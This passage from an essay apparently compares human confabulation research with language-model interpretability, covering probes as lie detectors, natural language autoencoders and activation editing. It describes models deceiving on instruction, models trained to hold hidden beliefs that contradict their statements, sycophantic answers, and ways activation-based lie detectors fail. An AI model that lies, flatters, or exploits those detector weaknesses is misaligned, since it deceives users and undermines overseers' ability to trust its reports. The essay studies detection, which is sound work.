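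People also learn from others how to explain themselves. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers relied on common theories about why anyone buys stockings, and the split-brain patient P.S. must have learned at some point what people use shovels for. But he did not learn from a psychology textbook how split-brain patients answer questions, whereas a language model may have.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites two studies that tracked models' descriptions of themselves through training. One concluded that models learn the vocabulary in training and do not read it off their internal states. The other found that the descriptions changed most when developers trained a model on example conversations. These findings concern self-description in general, so they make imitation more likely in the confabulation cases but do not show that it happened there.

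A direct test would be to remove every account of these experiments from the training text and see whether the model still invented reasons, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask about something no human text explains. The experiment with Gregor Samsa's washing machine came close. Researchers had generated his preferences at random, so a model that stated them accurately could not have been imitating anyone's explanation.

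### No hemispheres and nothing cut

Dehaene and Naccache compared the J-space with the human brain in more detail than anyone else in these debates. They helped develop the theory that inspired the J-space research, so they are not neutral judges of whether it fits. According to their theory, the brain consists mostly of specialised processes that work without awareness, and we become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a "global workspace" that makes it available to all these processes.

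They find many similarities. Besides its role in reports and flexible reasoning, many parts of the model read from the J-space and write to it. Other features match less well:

| Human workspace | J-space |
|---|---|
| Holds three or four items by most estimates | Holds about 25 word directions, but perhaps only six distinct ideas |
| Content enters suddenly and completely or not at all | Ambiguous input stays ambiguous in early layers, and later layers settle on one reading |
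| Probably relies on special neurons with long connections | Uses the same units as everything else in the model |
| Activity loops between brain areas and sustains itself | Information passes through the layers once for each token |

The model also lacks a body, a brain stem that controls sleep and waking, and any lasting memory of its conversations.

Some neuroscientists think that the blind side of G.Y., a patient with blindsight, lacks signals returning to the primary visual cortex. Similarly, no signal returns to an earlier layer within one pass through a model. If those neuroscientists are right, a model has a counterpart to G.Y.'s blind side but none to his sighted side, so it lacks the contrast that made his case interesting.

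Dehaene and Naccache mention two things that reduce this difference. Successive layers can carry out successive steps of a calculation, as a loop would over time, and each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. They also describe a test borrowed from research on learning. People can unconsciously learn that one stimulus predicts another if the two overlap, but apparently not if a second or two passes between them. Researchers at Anthropic built a version for Claude using word sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "violin" at the start means "river" at the end. In preliminary results, deleting the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. If this holds up, the J-space performs one function of the human workspace without the brain's loops.

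The comparison with split-brain patients is weaker. Surgery had cut P.S.'s speech off from the snow scene, so he had to guess at an explanation. A model explaining its answer can still draw on every earlier token in the conversation, including whatever led it to that answer, though it may fail to use this information.

Dehaene and Naccache wonder whether "a suitably partitioned model could ever host two J-spaces that occasionally disagree", but they don't say how to build one. A researcher could try training a model in two halves that exchange no information, where one half can write text and the other can only choose a card. She would show each half a different picture, let both choose, and prompt the half that writes to explain both choices. It might make up a reason, as P.S. did, or answer "I don't know".

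This would be a cleaner experiment than the original because nobody could object that some deeper connection had survived, or that one half had noticed the other's face twitch. She would have to avoid using claws and snow as stimuli, though, because the half that writes would probably have read about P.S.

### Who makes the guess

A probe's accuracy is not equivalent to a blindsight patient's accuracy, although both involve information missing from a verbal report. D.B. himself pointed towards a light he denied seeing, but when a probe classifies a sentence as true, the guess comes from a classifier that the researcher trained on labels she supplied, rather than from the language model.

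Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain the problem with a story about stock tips. A man's uncle is always wrong about which shares will rise, so the man reverses his uncle's predictions and does very well. The man's forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle tells him, but they are not his uncle's beliefs, and his uncle keeps buying the wrong shares.

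They also trained probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using true and false sentences about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, and tested them on a subject left out of training. On scientific facts, the last-layer probe was right 83% of the time. When they negated the facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), its accuracy fell to 41%, below chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 17%, so this one was tracking a less clear-cut feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences. Adding the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to its training raised its accuracy only to 53%.

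The second method they tested, which Burns and colleagues had introduced in 2022, doesn't need labels. It looks for a probe that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities, p and q, that add up to 1 and are not both close to a half. Training minimises the average of

loss = (1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

A probe can reach a very low loss without tracking truth. If it gives 0.97 to every sentence without a "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with one, its loss is 0² + 0.03² = 0.0009, close to the minimum of zero. Levinstein and Herrmann's probe for the last layer did nearly this, averaging 0.968 and 0.035. Across their experiments, such probes were right 50 to 57% of the time.

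These results are from 2023 and mostly concern one model. Villuri and colleagues showed with logic problems that probes do not always fail on negation. The harder problem, illustrated by the shop's stock list, is that labels cannot separate truth from anything that coincides with it in the examples.

Probes can also fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters, including conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested did poorly, especially at telling correct answers from incorrect ones given by the same character. Internal readings therefore also depend on who is speaking. If a model playing a flat-earther writes that the earth is flat, the probe's designer has to decide whether "true" means actually true or true according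 to the character.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and verified those beliefs using the models' written reasoning and other tasks. Cooney then compared four lie detectors. When 31 open models lied because a prompt gave them a reason to, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. The detector that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

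### Translating activations into sentences

A probe gives a score for one property that the researcher chose in advance. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into several short pieces of English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
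2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training adjusts both so that the rebuilt activation comes as close as possible to the original.

For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows that a description picks out the right activation, but not that the description explains what the activation does. Suppose a description consists of a list of words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a claim that the model is choosing a gentler way to break bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list. The reconstruction might be just as good if the claim were missing, or if it were replaced with a claim that the model was working out the reader's social class.

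The comparison here is with split-brain patients and choice blindness. The verbalizer is a language model that receives a model's state after the event and produces a fluent account of it, as Gazzaniga thought the left hemisphere does. Before the joint training, developers also teach it to write such accounts using summaries by another language model. The verbalizer was meant to check a model's explanations, but it can therefore make up explanations of its own.

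There is evidence that the wording matters somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated ones, which suggests that false claims also help reconstruction when they are close to the truth. All of these claims were about the text the model had read rather than what it was doing with the text, which is what an auditor most wants to check.

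Editing a model's internal state is a better test of what that state represents. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original feature had not represented Texas, the swap should have failed.

The same check can work on translated descriptions. One description indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt the activation from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link. They recommend testing a sample of explanations this way and labelling the rest as hypotheses. This is sensible, but an edit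 may show that a state affects a choice without showing whether that state is a belief, an instruction or a leaning towards an answer.

### Lying, inventing and pleasing

Grassi and colleagues could ask their participants afterwards whether they had believed their own explanations. Asking a model the same question only produces another answer, which may be false for the same reason as the first. This weakens the comparison with choice blindness, where it matters a great deal whether a participant was sincere or playing along.

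Shanahan and colleagues suggest repeating and varying a question to find out why a model gives a false answer. If a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may answer that France are the champions, and it will give that answer every time. This resembles a person's honest mistake. A model that is making things up will give very different answers when someone regenerates the reply. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may also be consistent with one buyer, but it has to change its story to suit what each buyer already knows. It might lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age, so someone who plays both buyers can detect the deception.

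The shop's model could have told the owner "sold out" for any of these reasons, or because it was trying to please her:

| Reason for "sold out" | Same question 20 times | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It made the answer up | Sometimes "sold out", sometimes "in stock" | Chance |
| It has the wrong information | "Sold out" nearly every time | A corrected stock list |
| It is agreeing with the owner | "Sold out" nearly every time | The owner no longer says she expects this |
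| It is following an instruction to deceive her | "Sold out" nearly every time | Someone removes the instruction |

The first column of results depends on the sampling temperature. At a very low temperature, a model will repeat even an invented answer, so the researcher has to raise the temperature or look at the probabilities directly.

Repeating the question also fails to detect the kind of confabulation that psychologists study. Claude would probably describe carrying the 1 every time someone asked how it added 36 and 59, because that is how people describe addition, so this test would classify its explanation as an honest mistake. The tracing experiment revealed the confabulation only because researchers could compare the explanation with the computation.

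Deliberate lies are easier to study when researchers cause them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. This rules out ignorance and mostly rules out invention. But because the definition requires an instruction to deceive, it can't identify lies that nobody asked for. Cooney's approach of checking the belief on other tasks comes closer to identifying them, though only for beliefs that he trained into the models.

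An answer can also have more than one source. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2021 experiment in which Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface to study choice blindness. People's reports of what they had decided reflected both the evidence in their own brains and the feedback they received, and misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. A model with weak evidence about whether there is paper might likewise follow the owner's opinion more than a model that has just read the stock list. Varying both how clear the stock list is and what the owner expects would show how much each contributes.

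### Where models are better subjects

A researcher can restart a model from exactly the same state as often as she likes, so she could settle the dispute over Petitmengin's interviews, at least for models. After the model makes a single choice, she could copy the conversation and continue one copy with questions about how the model chose and the other with equally long questions about the options. She could then try the switch in both.

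Researchers can also record everything that happens inside a model and undo any change they make to it. Dehaene and Naccache write that swapping one conscious content for another, as the language swap did with "Spanish" and "French", "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

These advantages are limited because running one model a thousand times, like testing one person a thousand times, gives a precise result about that model only. Szeider's main effect came from 283 uses of the reset tool, but these took place in 40 sessions with just four models, so he had to account for uses in the same session not being independent.

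Even a complete recording of a model's activity has to be interpreted. To trace how a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin", researchers first had to train a more readable substitute for part of the model, and then do a lot of work by hand on that one question. Outsiders often can't make such a recording. Szeider could use his four models only through their developers' online services, so he couldn't check inside them whether the reset tool had changed anything besides the rating.
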